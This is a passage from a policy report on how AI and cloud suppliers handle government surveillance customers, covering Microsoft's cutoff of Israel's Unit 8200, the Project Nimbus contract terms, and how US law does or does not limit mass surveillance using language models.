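Outsiders found the misuse in nearly every case. That partly reflects which cases become public, since a company that catches a customer may never announce it, and NSO could have caught some of its five unnamed cases itself. Still, there is little public evidence that any vendor's routine monitoring has exposed a serious abuse. Publicity and the threat of losing business in the United States seem to have done more to make vendors act sooner.

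This is a particular problem for AI, because the outside detection that worked on spyware vendors would mostly fail. Amnesty and Citizen Lab could find traces of hacking tools on victims' phones, and WhatsApp could see attacks passing through its own service. A model that summarises an intercepted call leaves nothing on the caller's phone, so the people in the province would have no evidence to send to a laboratory.

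### What carries over to AI models

Where the model runs determines how much of this a developer could copy. The table compares a hosted model, one installed on a classified government network, and one whose weights anybody can download.

| Feature | Hosted | Classified network | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the customer | Yes, if resellers pass on the name | Yes | No |
| Fix the permitted purpose | By contract | By contract | By a public licence that is hard to enforce |
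| Keep track of copies | Unnecessary, as the host keeps the model | With the agency's cooperation | No |
| Check how the customer uses it | Where the host keeps logs | With the agency's cooperation | No |
| Suspend on breach | The host can cut access | New versions and support only, unless the model needs renewal | Support only |

End use is easier to monitor for a hosted model than for a missile. The supplier never hands the model over, so there is no stock to count, and the host can record a customer's requests and stop answering them. But to check the ministry's use, the developer's reviewers would have to read what it sends, including transcripts of private calls, which would further intrude on the privacy of people in the province. The developer could reduce that intrusion by checking the instructions that analysts write and how many calls they submit, and opening transcripts only when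 those look wrong. It would also have to arrange this with the cloud company, which usually holds the records.

The arms comparison works best for custody, which is what arms inspectors check best. An agency using a model on a classified network can confirm which servers hold the weights and who has access to them, but it has far less reason to show the developer which calls it analysed. The developer could keep some control by following the State Department's advice about renewable licence keys. If the model stopped working unless its licence was renewed every six months, the developer would have regular occasions to ask questions. Military customers would object that such a model could fail them in a war, and the Pentagon, which treated Anthropic's purely contractual limits as a threat, would be unlikely to buy one. Alternatively, an inspector from outside the agency, with security clearance,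 could examine a sample of its logs without giving the company any power over operations. This would give the developer less control but would meet most of the military's objection. The inspector would need to be able to report a breach to someone with the power to act on it.

Almost none of this approach works for models with downloadable weights. The developer doesn't know who has the weights and can't take them back, and the American export rule doesn't cover them. The developer can still refuse to tune the model for a security service or to help one run it. Otherwise, its only effective check is before release, when it can test how well the model identifies dissidents in intercepted conversations and decide whether to publish it.

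## Refusing or cutting off a government customer

A supplier that cannot see how a security agency uses its technology may only be able to decide whether to sell. Some employees and human rights groups conclude that suppliers should refuse to sell to certain agencies, or stop once abuse comes to light. Their opponents answer that refusal weakens a country's defences, or changes nothing because the agency will buy from a less careful supplier. The best-documented case is Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to cut off services to an Israeli military unit, after reports that the unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. That case mostly concerns storage and translation, but a developer selling language models to an interior ministry would face the same choice.

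### The case for refusing

Supporters of refusal argue that misuse is hard to detect after a sale. By the time a journalist or whistleblower reveals it, the agency may have used the product for years, and it can copy its data and move to another supplier. Spy agencies also differ from most customers because collecting information about people is their ordinary work. A supplier can assume that a health ministry will mostly use translation software harmlessly, but a unit that intercepts a whole population's calls will probably use it on those calls. Supporters therefore think a company chooses whether to take part in surveillance when it chooses whether to sell.

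Employees have pushed hardest for companies to refuse or cut off government customers. In 2018, thousands of Google staff signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, then a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to promise never to build warfare technology. At Microsoft, the group No Azure for Apartheid wants the company to end its contracts with Israel's military. By September 2025, more than a dozen Microsoft employees had been fired or arrested after protests over the war in Gaza, according to AP.

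Human rights organisations have often asked for less than a full cutoff. Google hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to vet a planned cloud contract with Israel. The consultancy advised Google to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). A supplier following this kind of advice could still sell an army email and office software, but not AI tools for sorting intercepted calls.

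Refusal is simpler than contract limits and monitoring because nobody has to define mass surveillance or read an agency's logs. Outsiders can also find out that a contract exists more easily than they can find out what an agency does under it. But refusal blocks good uses too. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages. Microsoft says it approved some requests and denied others, whereas a company that refused all military work would have denied them all.

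Microsoft's account suggests that a supplier can separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones by reviewing each request. Armies are unlikely to accept this outside an emergency, though. Emil Michael of the Pentagon objected to this kind of approval role when he thought Anthropic was asking for one.

### Google's pledge of 2018

After the protests, Google decided not to renew its Maven contract, and in June 2018 it published a set of AI principles. It pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

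Google still sold services to security agencies after making the pledge. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. The following year, The Intercept reported that Google had made its full range of cloud AI tools available to these customers. Nearly everything a cloud or AI company sells is general-purpose, so the pledge would cover very little if, as Google could argue, it applied only to surveillance technology and not to general services.

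In February 2025 Google removed both bans. Its executives argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. That spring, the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, advised shareholders to vote against an independent audit of the company's safeguards. The audit would have examined how Google determines whether customers' surveillance and military uses of its products contribute to human rights harms in conflict zones. The board cited the AI principles as one reason the company needed no further oversight, although Google had just deleted the parts about weapons and surveillance.

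Google's employees had won the pledge through protest but could not enforce it, and the company could drop it whenever its commercial interests or political views changed. Lasting protection would require something harder to reverse, such as a law.

### National defence

The history of the Israeli surveillance project is a good example of the defence argument. In 2015 Palestinians carried out a wave of stabbings in the West Bank and Israel. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, an intelligence officer who later commanded the surveillance agency Unit 8200, wrote that traditional agencies were "helpless" against people who might not know a day in advance that they would attack. An officer who served under him described Sariel's solution as "tracking everyone, all the time", according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove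 used to attack Palestinians*. Several intelligence sources told the magazine that the project had saved Israeli lives.

Surveillance can also occasionally spare Palestinians from attack. An intelligence source quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre described using Amazon's cloud to find out who was in a building where a senior Hamas member was hiding. The building was full of refugees and sick people, and the army called off the attack, partly because it feared further damage to Israel's image.

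Outsiders can't check how many lives the archive of calls saved, but such a large collection probably helped to stop at least one attack. That benefit has to be weighed against other uses. An officer who had served in the West Bank told +972 Magazine that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the archive. A supplier that withdraws disrupts both kinds of use without being able to measure either.

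Another version of the argument is about foreign control of a government's systems. The Israel Democracy Institute op-ed *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* warns that Israel's intelligence analysis, military command systems and even air-raid alerts depend on foreign companies' clouds, so a compliance officer abroad could switch them off during a war. This is a good reason for suppliers to explain in advance what would lead to a cutoff and to spare services that protect civilians, but a weaker reason to keep supplying mass surveillance. Microsoft's cutoff left its cybersecurity work for Israel in place.

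Yotam Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford, thinks that suppliers' restraint matters most when a country feels threatened. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, points out that courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and that an agency blamed for missing an attack has strong reasons to collect more. But he also asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself and not just to the use of its cloud, should worry about Word, Excel and Windows too. One sensible test is how much the product contributes to the surveillance. Storing a population's calls requires a capacity that few companies can offer, whereas an analyst can type notes in any word processor.

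### Substitution

Even if a use is wrong, refusal may not prevent it. If a careful supplier leaves and a careless one takes over, the people under surveillance gain nothing and lose the first supplier's leverage over the agency. Maven seems to support this concern, since the project continued as a Palantir system without Google, and later without Claude.

However, the argument assumes that a replacement is available, affordable and about as good. It also assumes that each supplier decides independently, although one company's departure may persuade others to leave or stay away. If every supplier accepted the argument, none would ever refuse a customer, even if a joint refusal would have worked. The Israeli case provides a test of some of these assumptions.

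### Microsoft and Unit 8200

After Mednick and colleagues reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology had risen sharply during the war, Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to establish more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that they had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no breach of its terms of service. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or on the clouds that other companies provided to the Israeli government.

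Those blind spots do not explain what the reviewers missed. On 6 August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was keeping its intercepted calls on Azure itself, in Microsoft's European data centres. The unit had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure it could store those of millions of people, and it aimed to handle "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military as a whole had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive of calls to plan deadly air strikes in Gaza.

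Microsoft and the journalists disagree about what the company knew. Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and the company's engineers then worked with the unit every day to build a separate, customised area of Azure. Microsoft says that Nadella attended only ten minutes of the meeting, that the work concerned cybersecurity, and that it knew nothing about the calls. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Both accounts could be largely true if the subsidiary did not pass on what it knew.

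On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Smith, the company's president, explained in a message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own business records (including financial statements, internal documents and emails). They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not read customers' content in this type of investigation. The records supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

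These business records can show that a customer stores a vast amount of data and pays for AI services, but they are unlikely to show whose voices are in the files or whether an officer used a call to choose a target. Microsoft depended on the journalists' sources for those details, and Smith thanked The Guardian for information that his company could not obtain itself. He was also more cautious than many headlines, reporting evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's story without saying that Microsoft had confirmed mass surveillance.

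Microsoft then invited the ministry to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The ministry apparently failed to do so, since Microsoft has not reported restoring the services.

A developer without logs could follow the same procedure with the interior ministry. If credible reports of abuse matched its own sales records, it could suspend the service and ask for an explanation, which would require the ministry to produce the evidence it holds. Some innocent agencies would lose service because they could not explain themselves without revealing real secrets. The procedure also would not address abuse that never reaches a journalist.

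### The outcome of the review

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026, as Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, reported. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and nobody had examined the ministry's data. Microsoft promised five improvements:

- more effective human rights checks before it signs national security contracts
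- a review of how it oversees employees with security clearances in certain countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, for example when a project changes or a conflict begins
- more guidance for employees on those policies
- a channel for employees to report concerns about its technology, anonymously if they wish.

The review of clearances addresses a real problem, since an employee cleared by a foreign government may learn things that he or she cannot tell the company. The stricter checks before a contract are partly in line with the view that the sale is the decision that matters. But none of the five changes lets Microsoft see more of what a customer does, and Microsoft announced no remedy for the people whose calls the unit had stored.

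The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that Microsoft's summary also omits the departures of several managers. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May after investigators from headquarters examined whether the branch had been open about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems (Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*). Headquarters apparently feared that other Israeli bodies were secretly breaking its terms while the branch ignored it, and that this could lead to lawsuits and fines in Europe (Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*).

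Another complaint followed on 7 December 2026, when the campaign group Ekō and a Dutch organisation, The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). Using documents from a Microsoft whistleblower, they allege that a Dutch data centre processes data from Al Munasseq, the Israeli permit app that the earlier Irish complaint also mentioned. Palestinians need the app to apply for permission to work, visit family or get medical care. Permit holders must also send a selfie with their phone's location switched on to prove that they have returned to the West Bank, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026).

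Microsoft replied that it took the allegations seriously but that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor what customers run on its cloud. More than a year after the cutoff, outsiders still relied on leaks to learn how Israel used the company's servers.

### What the cutoff changed

Unit 8200 had probably moved its archive of recorded calls before Microsoft acted. CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance* cites Guardian sources who said the unit appeared to have moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August report. The sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered questions about this, and it is unclear whether the data ever reached Amazon. Microsoft disabled the services about seven weeks after the report,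 so the unit mainly lost a place to store and analyse further calls.

An Israeli official told AP anonymously that the cutoff caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports that, according to other officials, the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing. The Israel Democracy Institute's op-ed, by contrast, says the cutoff has "already impacted signal intelligence", the analysis of intercepted communications.

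Both sides have an interest in their version. Officials want to reassure the public and discourage other companies from following Microsoft. The op-ed argues that Israel should build technology under its own control, and a damaging cutoff supports that argument. The op-ed does not identify a single lost intercept or delayed operation. The military's statements also deserve some scepticism. After the August report, its spokesperson said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data, yet Microsoft's records later showed the defence ministry using its Dutch storage and AI services.

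Losing Microsoft's services most likely slowed Unit 8200 without stopping its work. Analysts cited in Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) expected a move to another cloud to take time and technical work but not to paralyse the unit. The article said that the analysis used to prepare strikes in Gaza might become less efficient for a while. An organisation with a backup and another supplier is unlikely to stop operating, but it would probably need time to rebuild such a large system.

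By May 2026, the military's computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates reported by Globes. That left Microsoft mostly with simple products such as desktop software. Both sides were reportedly interested in renewing their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

Unit 8200 may not have needed another company. The military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft declined to tell AP how it would stop the military from moving its surveillance to one of them. The unit could also buy its own equipment. A source familiar with the project told +972 Magazine that this would have been significantly cheaper than using Azure, although others said the military's servers alone could not hold so much data.

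None of these accounts suggests that the military now records fewer Palestinian calls. The cutoff seems to have delayed and inconvenienced the unit, cost it some money, and helped Microsoft's rivals. The substitution argument therefore holds up fairly well here. The disruption still counts, though, because even a few weeks of slower analysis could prevent a wrongful arrest or cause the unit to miss an attack.

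### Project Nimbus

The companies that gained the business had accepted contract terms that make a similar cutoff much harder. Google knew this before it bid. In an internal report from January 2021, its staff warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its cloud and could not restrict what kinds of information the defence ministry or security service stored there. Customers would be entitled to use the services for anything that didn't violate the laws that applied to them. According to a later internal report, Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, and Google would have little opportunity to leave. Google also expected its Israeli data centre to bring in $3.3 billion from private companies and the state between 2023 and 2027.

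Israel's contract with Google and Amazon is essentially the "any lawful use" standard without a practical right to leave. When reporters asked an Israeli finance ministry lawyer in 2021 whether a company could ever end its service to the government, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." According to The Wire, leaked Israeli documents, including a final version of the contract, bar Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products even if that use breaches their terms of service. The Guardian reported that Israel wanted protection in case employees and shareholders pressured the companies. The companies also had to agree to a secret code for alerting Israel when a foreign court ordered them to hand over its data. The companies deny evading their legal obligations.

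| | Microsoft | Google and Amazon under Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Standard commercial terms | Terms adjusted for Israel |
| Suspension for misuse | Allowed, and used in 2025 | Reportedly forbidden |
| Where the data is | Partly in Europe | Data centres in Israel |
| Foreign investigations | Open to complaints in Ireland and the Netherlands | Google must resist foreign governments' requests for data |

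Google says that its acceptable use policy applies to Nimbus, and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Contract documents and a company email reviewed by The Intercept (2024) show that Nimbus operates under an "adjusted" policy written with the Israeli government, not Google's general terms of service. Google's staff thought the acceptable use policy posed little risk to the deal, because it seemed aimed at things like computer viruses and sexual images, which a government was unlikely to post. Classified work reportedly falls under a separate contract, and Google did not answer when asked whether it was involved.

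The Israel Democracy Institute's op-ed treats Nimbus as another system that American companies could switch off for misuse. The companies may be technically able to do this, but if the leaked terms are accurate, it would break the contract. A supplier that signs such terms gives up the option of cutting off a customer that persists in serious abuse, which both the State Department and the UN Guiding Principles recommend. Google could have followed BSR's advice before signing, by insisting on an exception for the military's use of AI or by walking away, but it probably couldn't do so afterwards.

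The digital rights group EFF argues that Microsoft's experience should have been warning enough for Google and Amazon. It wants them to publish an independent human rights assessment of Nimbus and commit to suspending services. If the reported terms are accurate, the companies could probably keep that commitment only by renegotiating the contract or risking a lawsuit in Israel.

### When withdrawal reduces harm

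Suppose the developer learns that the interior ministry's police are using its model to find and arrest peaceful protesters. How much the developer can achieve by cutting off the ministry depends mainly on what the ministry can use instead.

| Situation | Likely effect of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| No other model works in the province's dialect | The ministry loses much of its ability to analyse calls until somebody trains a replacement |
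| Several similar models are for sale | A delay of days to months while the ministry switches |
| The model already runs on the ministry's own network | Little effect until the ministry needs a new version |
| The only willing rivals promise never to suspend service | The work resumes, and the ministry has even less to fear from a supplier |

The second situation is the usual one for language models. An agency can replace a model more easily than it can move thousands of terabytes of recordings, especially if its integrator already offers several models. Some systems keep running after a cutoff, as one in Mali did after an account ban. A customised model is harder to replace than a standard one, so a developer that customised its model for the ministry would usually do more good by leaving than one that sold the standard version. A cloud company that hosts both the recordings and the model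 could cause more disruption than either developer, if it acted before the ministry copied its data.

Refusing a government customer at the start usually works better than cutting it off later. The government has to find another supplier in both cases, but after an early refusal it has no working system to use while it looks for one. The developer also avoids shutting down an emergency line or another service that people have come to depend on.

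Withdrawal could still be worthwhile if it deterred others, but the evidence from Israel is discouraging. In 2022, Israel's justice ministry warned that European human rights laws could lead to orders restricting the country's cloud services, but Unit 8200 continued its project with Microsoft. After the cutoff, Israel Hayom said it supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's argument that Israel must become self-sufficient in security industries. Berger warns that agencies in other countries may also avoid private suppliers if cutoffs become common. An agency that fears a cutoff may therefore choose a supplier that cannot withdraw instead of giving up the surveillance.

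Suppliers might be easier to influence. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, called Microsoft's decision "a wake-up call" to other companies, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* predicted that some companies might use the precedent to cut ties with Israel while rivals took the business. So far the second prediction looks more accurate, since Amazon and Google reportedly gained work and apparently kept Nimbus in place. One company's departure would deter more if other suppliers adopted the same limit or a law required them to.

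A developer may have to cut off a government customer even if the surveillance would continue without its model. If it knows that the model is helping the police jail peaceful protesters, its help is not acceptable just because another company would provide the same service, just as a burglar's driver is not excused because someone else could have driven. If the developer has evidence that a less accurate replacement would lead to more wrongful arrests, it might reasonably stay for a short, fixed period to press for specific changes. In the meantime, it should stop the services that contribute most directly to the arrests.

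A supplier that leaves is also still responsible for its earlier involvement. Microsoft's engineers helped build the separate area of Azure for Unit 8200. Under the UN Guiding Principles, that help counts towards a finding that Microsoft contributed to any resulting harm, even if the engineers did not know what the unit would store there. A developer in a similar position with the interior ministry should preserve its contracts, sales records and messages when it leaves, because a prisoner may need them to prove what the police bought.

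## Whether "lawful use" rules out mass surveillance

American law forbids some mass surveillance but not all of it, so the Pentagon and Amodei are both partly right in their dispute over "any lawful use" terms. The Pentagon argues roughly that a developer loses little by accepting those terms and dropping its own ban, because the law already forbids mass surveillance. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as ClickOrlando (2026) reported. Amodei replied that US law permits some of it. The law tightly controls how agencies intercept messages or force companies to hand over records. It has far fewer rules about data that agencies buy or how they analyse what they already hold, and language models are used mostly for analysis.

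### The Fourth Amendment and data that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a judge's warrant. For decades it protected little of what people gave to companies, under a rule lawyers call the third-party doctrine. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not expect privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. It reached the same conclusion about dialled phone numbers in 1979.

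The U.S. Supreme Court has since refused to apply the doctrine to the location of people's phones. In 2018 it held that obtaining a week of a person's location records from a phone company's masts was a search. In June, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended that protection to shorter periods. Police investigating a robbery had made Google produce the locations of all phones within 150 metres of a credit union over one hour, and then the movements of some of those phones over two hours. Google recorded each phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Writing for the majority, Justice Kagan rejected the government's argument that two hours of records revealed too little to count as a search, because even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

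Chatrie was about data that the police forced a company to hand over. The ruling leaves open whether the government may buy the same information from a data broker, as any private customer can, according to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that the court's reasoning should cover purchases too. Someone who installs a torch app or a prayer app does not mean to share their movements with a broker, and it makes little sense for them to lose their rights because the government paid for the data.

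The argument is persuasive, but a court could answer that the Fourth Amendment limits only what the government takes, so it doesn't cover data bought from a willing seller. A ruling may also be years away. Agencies rarely reveal their purchases, so few people can find one to challenge, and the Chatrie case took seven years to produce a decision. By then Google had moved the data at issue onto users' own phones.

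### Foreign intelligence and Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order for each person whose communications an agency intercepts inside the United States. A judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An American agency that intercepted every call in a city, as the interior ministry does in its province, would break this law.

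Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, is the main exception. It lets agencies target foreigners abroad and obtain their calls and messages from American phone and internet companies without individual orders. A special court approves the general procedures once a year. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

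Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorisations last until their own expiry dates. The court reportedly approved the latest one in March 2026. The Brennan Center, a legal research group that favours tighter limits on surveillance, calculates that this authorisation runs until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, agencies will generally need an individual order for each target.

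When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agency collects that message too. The FBI can then search the collection for a particular American without a warrant. It counted 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center testified that the FBI had not tracked all its searches, so the true numbers may be much higher.

Judges disagree about whether these searches need a warrant. The special court has held four times that reading lawfully collected messages is not a new search under the Fourth Amendment, according to CSIS's *Section 702*, which defends that position. In February 2025 a federal trial court became the first to disagree, requiring a warrant, with some exceptions, for each search that uses an American's name or other identifier. The case was on appeal when the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami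 and the Warrant Requirement* described it.

These arguments assume that an analyst searches by typing in an American's details. A language model could read every message in the collection and pick out suspicious ones without anyone entering a name. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, says the law allows only targeted searches of such archives. That should rule out an open-ended request, but it is unclear whether officials or judges would treat a model's reading as a search for an American.

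### Rules the executive can change

Ronald Reagan issued Executive Order 12333 in 1981, and a president can rewrite it without Congress. The order governs much of the intelligence gathering that falls outside FISA, especially abroad, where agencies may also pick up Americans' communications. The technology writer Mike Masnick therefore said that OpenAI's agreement, which cites the order, "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

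The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits the use of the military as police. Only Congress can repeal it, but a president can invoke exceptions that Congress has written, such as the Insurrection Act. In 2025 President Trump deployed more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities to police protests, according to Just Security. The Posse Comitatus Act mainly restrains soldiers who arrest or search people, so it may not restrain a military analyst who studies data. It does not apply to civilian agencies such as the FBI or ICE.

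The Pentagon's directives may be the strictest rules that OpenAI's contract cites. For intelligence work, the contract refers to directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose" for handling private information. An agency would struggle to find such a purpose for profiling a whole American city. But the executive branch wrote these directives and can replace them.

| Rule | Who can loosen it | Effect for foreigners abroad |
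|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | The Supreme Court, by reinterpreting it | Generally none |
| FISA | Congress | Section 702 exists to target them |
| Executive Order 12333 | The president alone | Authorises spying on them |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Congress, though the president can invoke exceptions | None; it concerns domestic law |
| Pentagon directives | The executive alone | A foreign intelligence purpose is easy to state |

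Officials can also stretch the law without amending it. After the September 2001 attacks, government lawyers claimed that President George W. Bush had the constitutional power to order warrantless bulk collection of phone and internet records, including Americans'. The government later placed the programme under court supervision, and Congress eventually ended it. In June 2026 two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to replace the expired surveillance powers.

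### Profiles of a million residents

Suppose a federal agency buys a year of phone location and advertising data on a million residents of an American city and has a language model write a profile of each person. The table covers this case and what the agency might do next. It includes the Privacy Act of 1974, which OpenAI's published clauses do not cite. The Act limits the files agencies keep on citizens and permanent residents, with broad exemptions for police and intelligence work.

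| Step | Rule that applies | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agency buys the data | None clearly; courts have not decided whether the Fourth Amendment covers purchases | The sale goes ahead |
| The model links each phone to a name | None specific to linking | No obstacle |
| The model writes the profiles | The Privacy Act; at the Pentagon, also its directives | Some limits, depending on the agency and its stated purpose |
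| An official lists everyone who attended a protest | The First Amendment and the Privacy Act | Possibly a lawsuit, if anyone finds out |
| The agency adds messages collected under Section 702 | FISA's search rules | Internal approval for FBI searches about Americans |
| The agency taps a resident's phone or arrests them | The Fourth Amendment; FISA for intelligence taps | A court order for the tap; probable cause for the arrest |

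Brokers often identify phones by an advertising code instead of a name or number. ICE has argued that buying data labelled this way removes any Fourth Amendment problem, a claim that Laperruque and Ringrose call spurious. The code hides very little, since the addresses where a phone is located every night and every weekday are usually enough to single out one person. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per attempt on identifying forum users. At that rate, linking phones to names for a whole city of one million people would cost $1 million to $4 million.

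The clearest legal protections apply when officials single out a resident for a wiretap or an arrest, after an agency has already profiled everyone else. Federal law sets no general limit on what the government can do with commercially available data, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). A model could search a city's records for patterns and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, according to Astral Codex Ten.

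The legal label an agency chooses for its work also affects what a contract allows. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA work mostly under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, while military operations fall under Title 10. The Defense Intelligence Agency does both. Legal scholars say the boundary is increasingly blurred, so a contract that excludes work under one title may still allow similar analysis under the other.

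### The Pentagon's reply

Besides Parnell's statement, the department assured OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and planned none. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon has said its guidelines already prohibit using AI for such surveillance.

The department's argument that "lawful use" rules out mass surveillance is strong for wiretapping. An agency that listened in bulk to calls between Americans in the United States would break the law, whatever its contract with a developer permitted. The argument is much weaker for purchased data. The Brennan Center explains in an account of the war in Iran that Maven, the military's intelligence system, already searches data from brokers and social media, along with satellite images, to pick out people and objects of interest. The military could profile Americans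 without building a new system, though this does not show that it does.

The assurance also depends on what officials count as surveillance. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching its databases en masse, and calls building those databases "gathering".

If the department has no plans for mass surveillance, a contractual ban should barely affect it. It might still refuse one on principle, because it does not want suppliers to set terms. But its talks with Anthropic reportedly stalled partly over the analysis of bulk data on Americans, which suggests that it wanted to be free to do that analysis.

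### Bills in Congress

Several proposals in 2026 would turn the Pentagon's assurance into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee (U.S. Senate's *S. 4113* (2026)). It would ban the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). A summary by congress.wiki describes this as a restriction on monitoring or targeting people in the United States without an "individualized legal basis". The Pentagon is very unlikely to have such a basis for each of a million residents, so the bill would probably stop it from making the profiles. ICE and the FBI could continue, because the bill covers only the Pentagon.

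In June, Slotkin expected the annual defence bill to include her proposal, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a similar measure that month, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.

An amendment by Representative Valerie Foushee, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, is narrower. It would deny defence funding to AI systems for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if police did it, or that would violate the Privacy Act. If courts decide that agencies don't need a warrant to buy data, the warrant provision would not stop them from buying it.

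*Important Asia Provisions* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. On 18 November, negotiators were still working on a joint text. It is unclear whether any of the three AI proposals survived.

Other bills concern Section 702. H.R. 8035 would extend it unchanged. S. 3893 would require a warrant to search the collected communications for Americans and would narrow the range of companies that must help. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms (Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The government warns that a delay would endanger lives.

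The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would most directly address the profiling example, by stopping agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed a version in 2024, but the Senate did not. In November 2026 the EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to close the same gap. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

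### People outside the United States

The proposed warrant rule for Section 702 would protect only Americans. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's homes in Mexico, and agencies may legally watch foreigners in their own countries, individually or in bulk. An agency can target a journalist in Jakarta who uses an American email service if officials expect her messages to contain foreign intelligence, even if nobody suspects her of a crime. The agency would then also collect her sources' messages to her.

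If the agency bought data on a million residents of Jakarta, it would face even fewer obstacles than in the American city. Most of those residents would have no protection under the Fourth Amendment or the Privacy Act, and the agency could easily name a foreign intelligence purpose.

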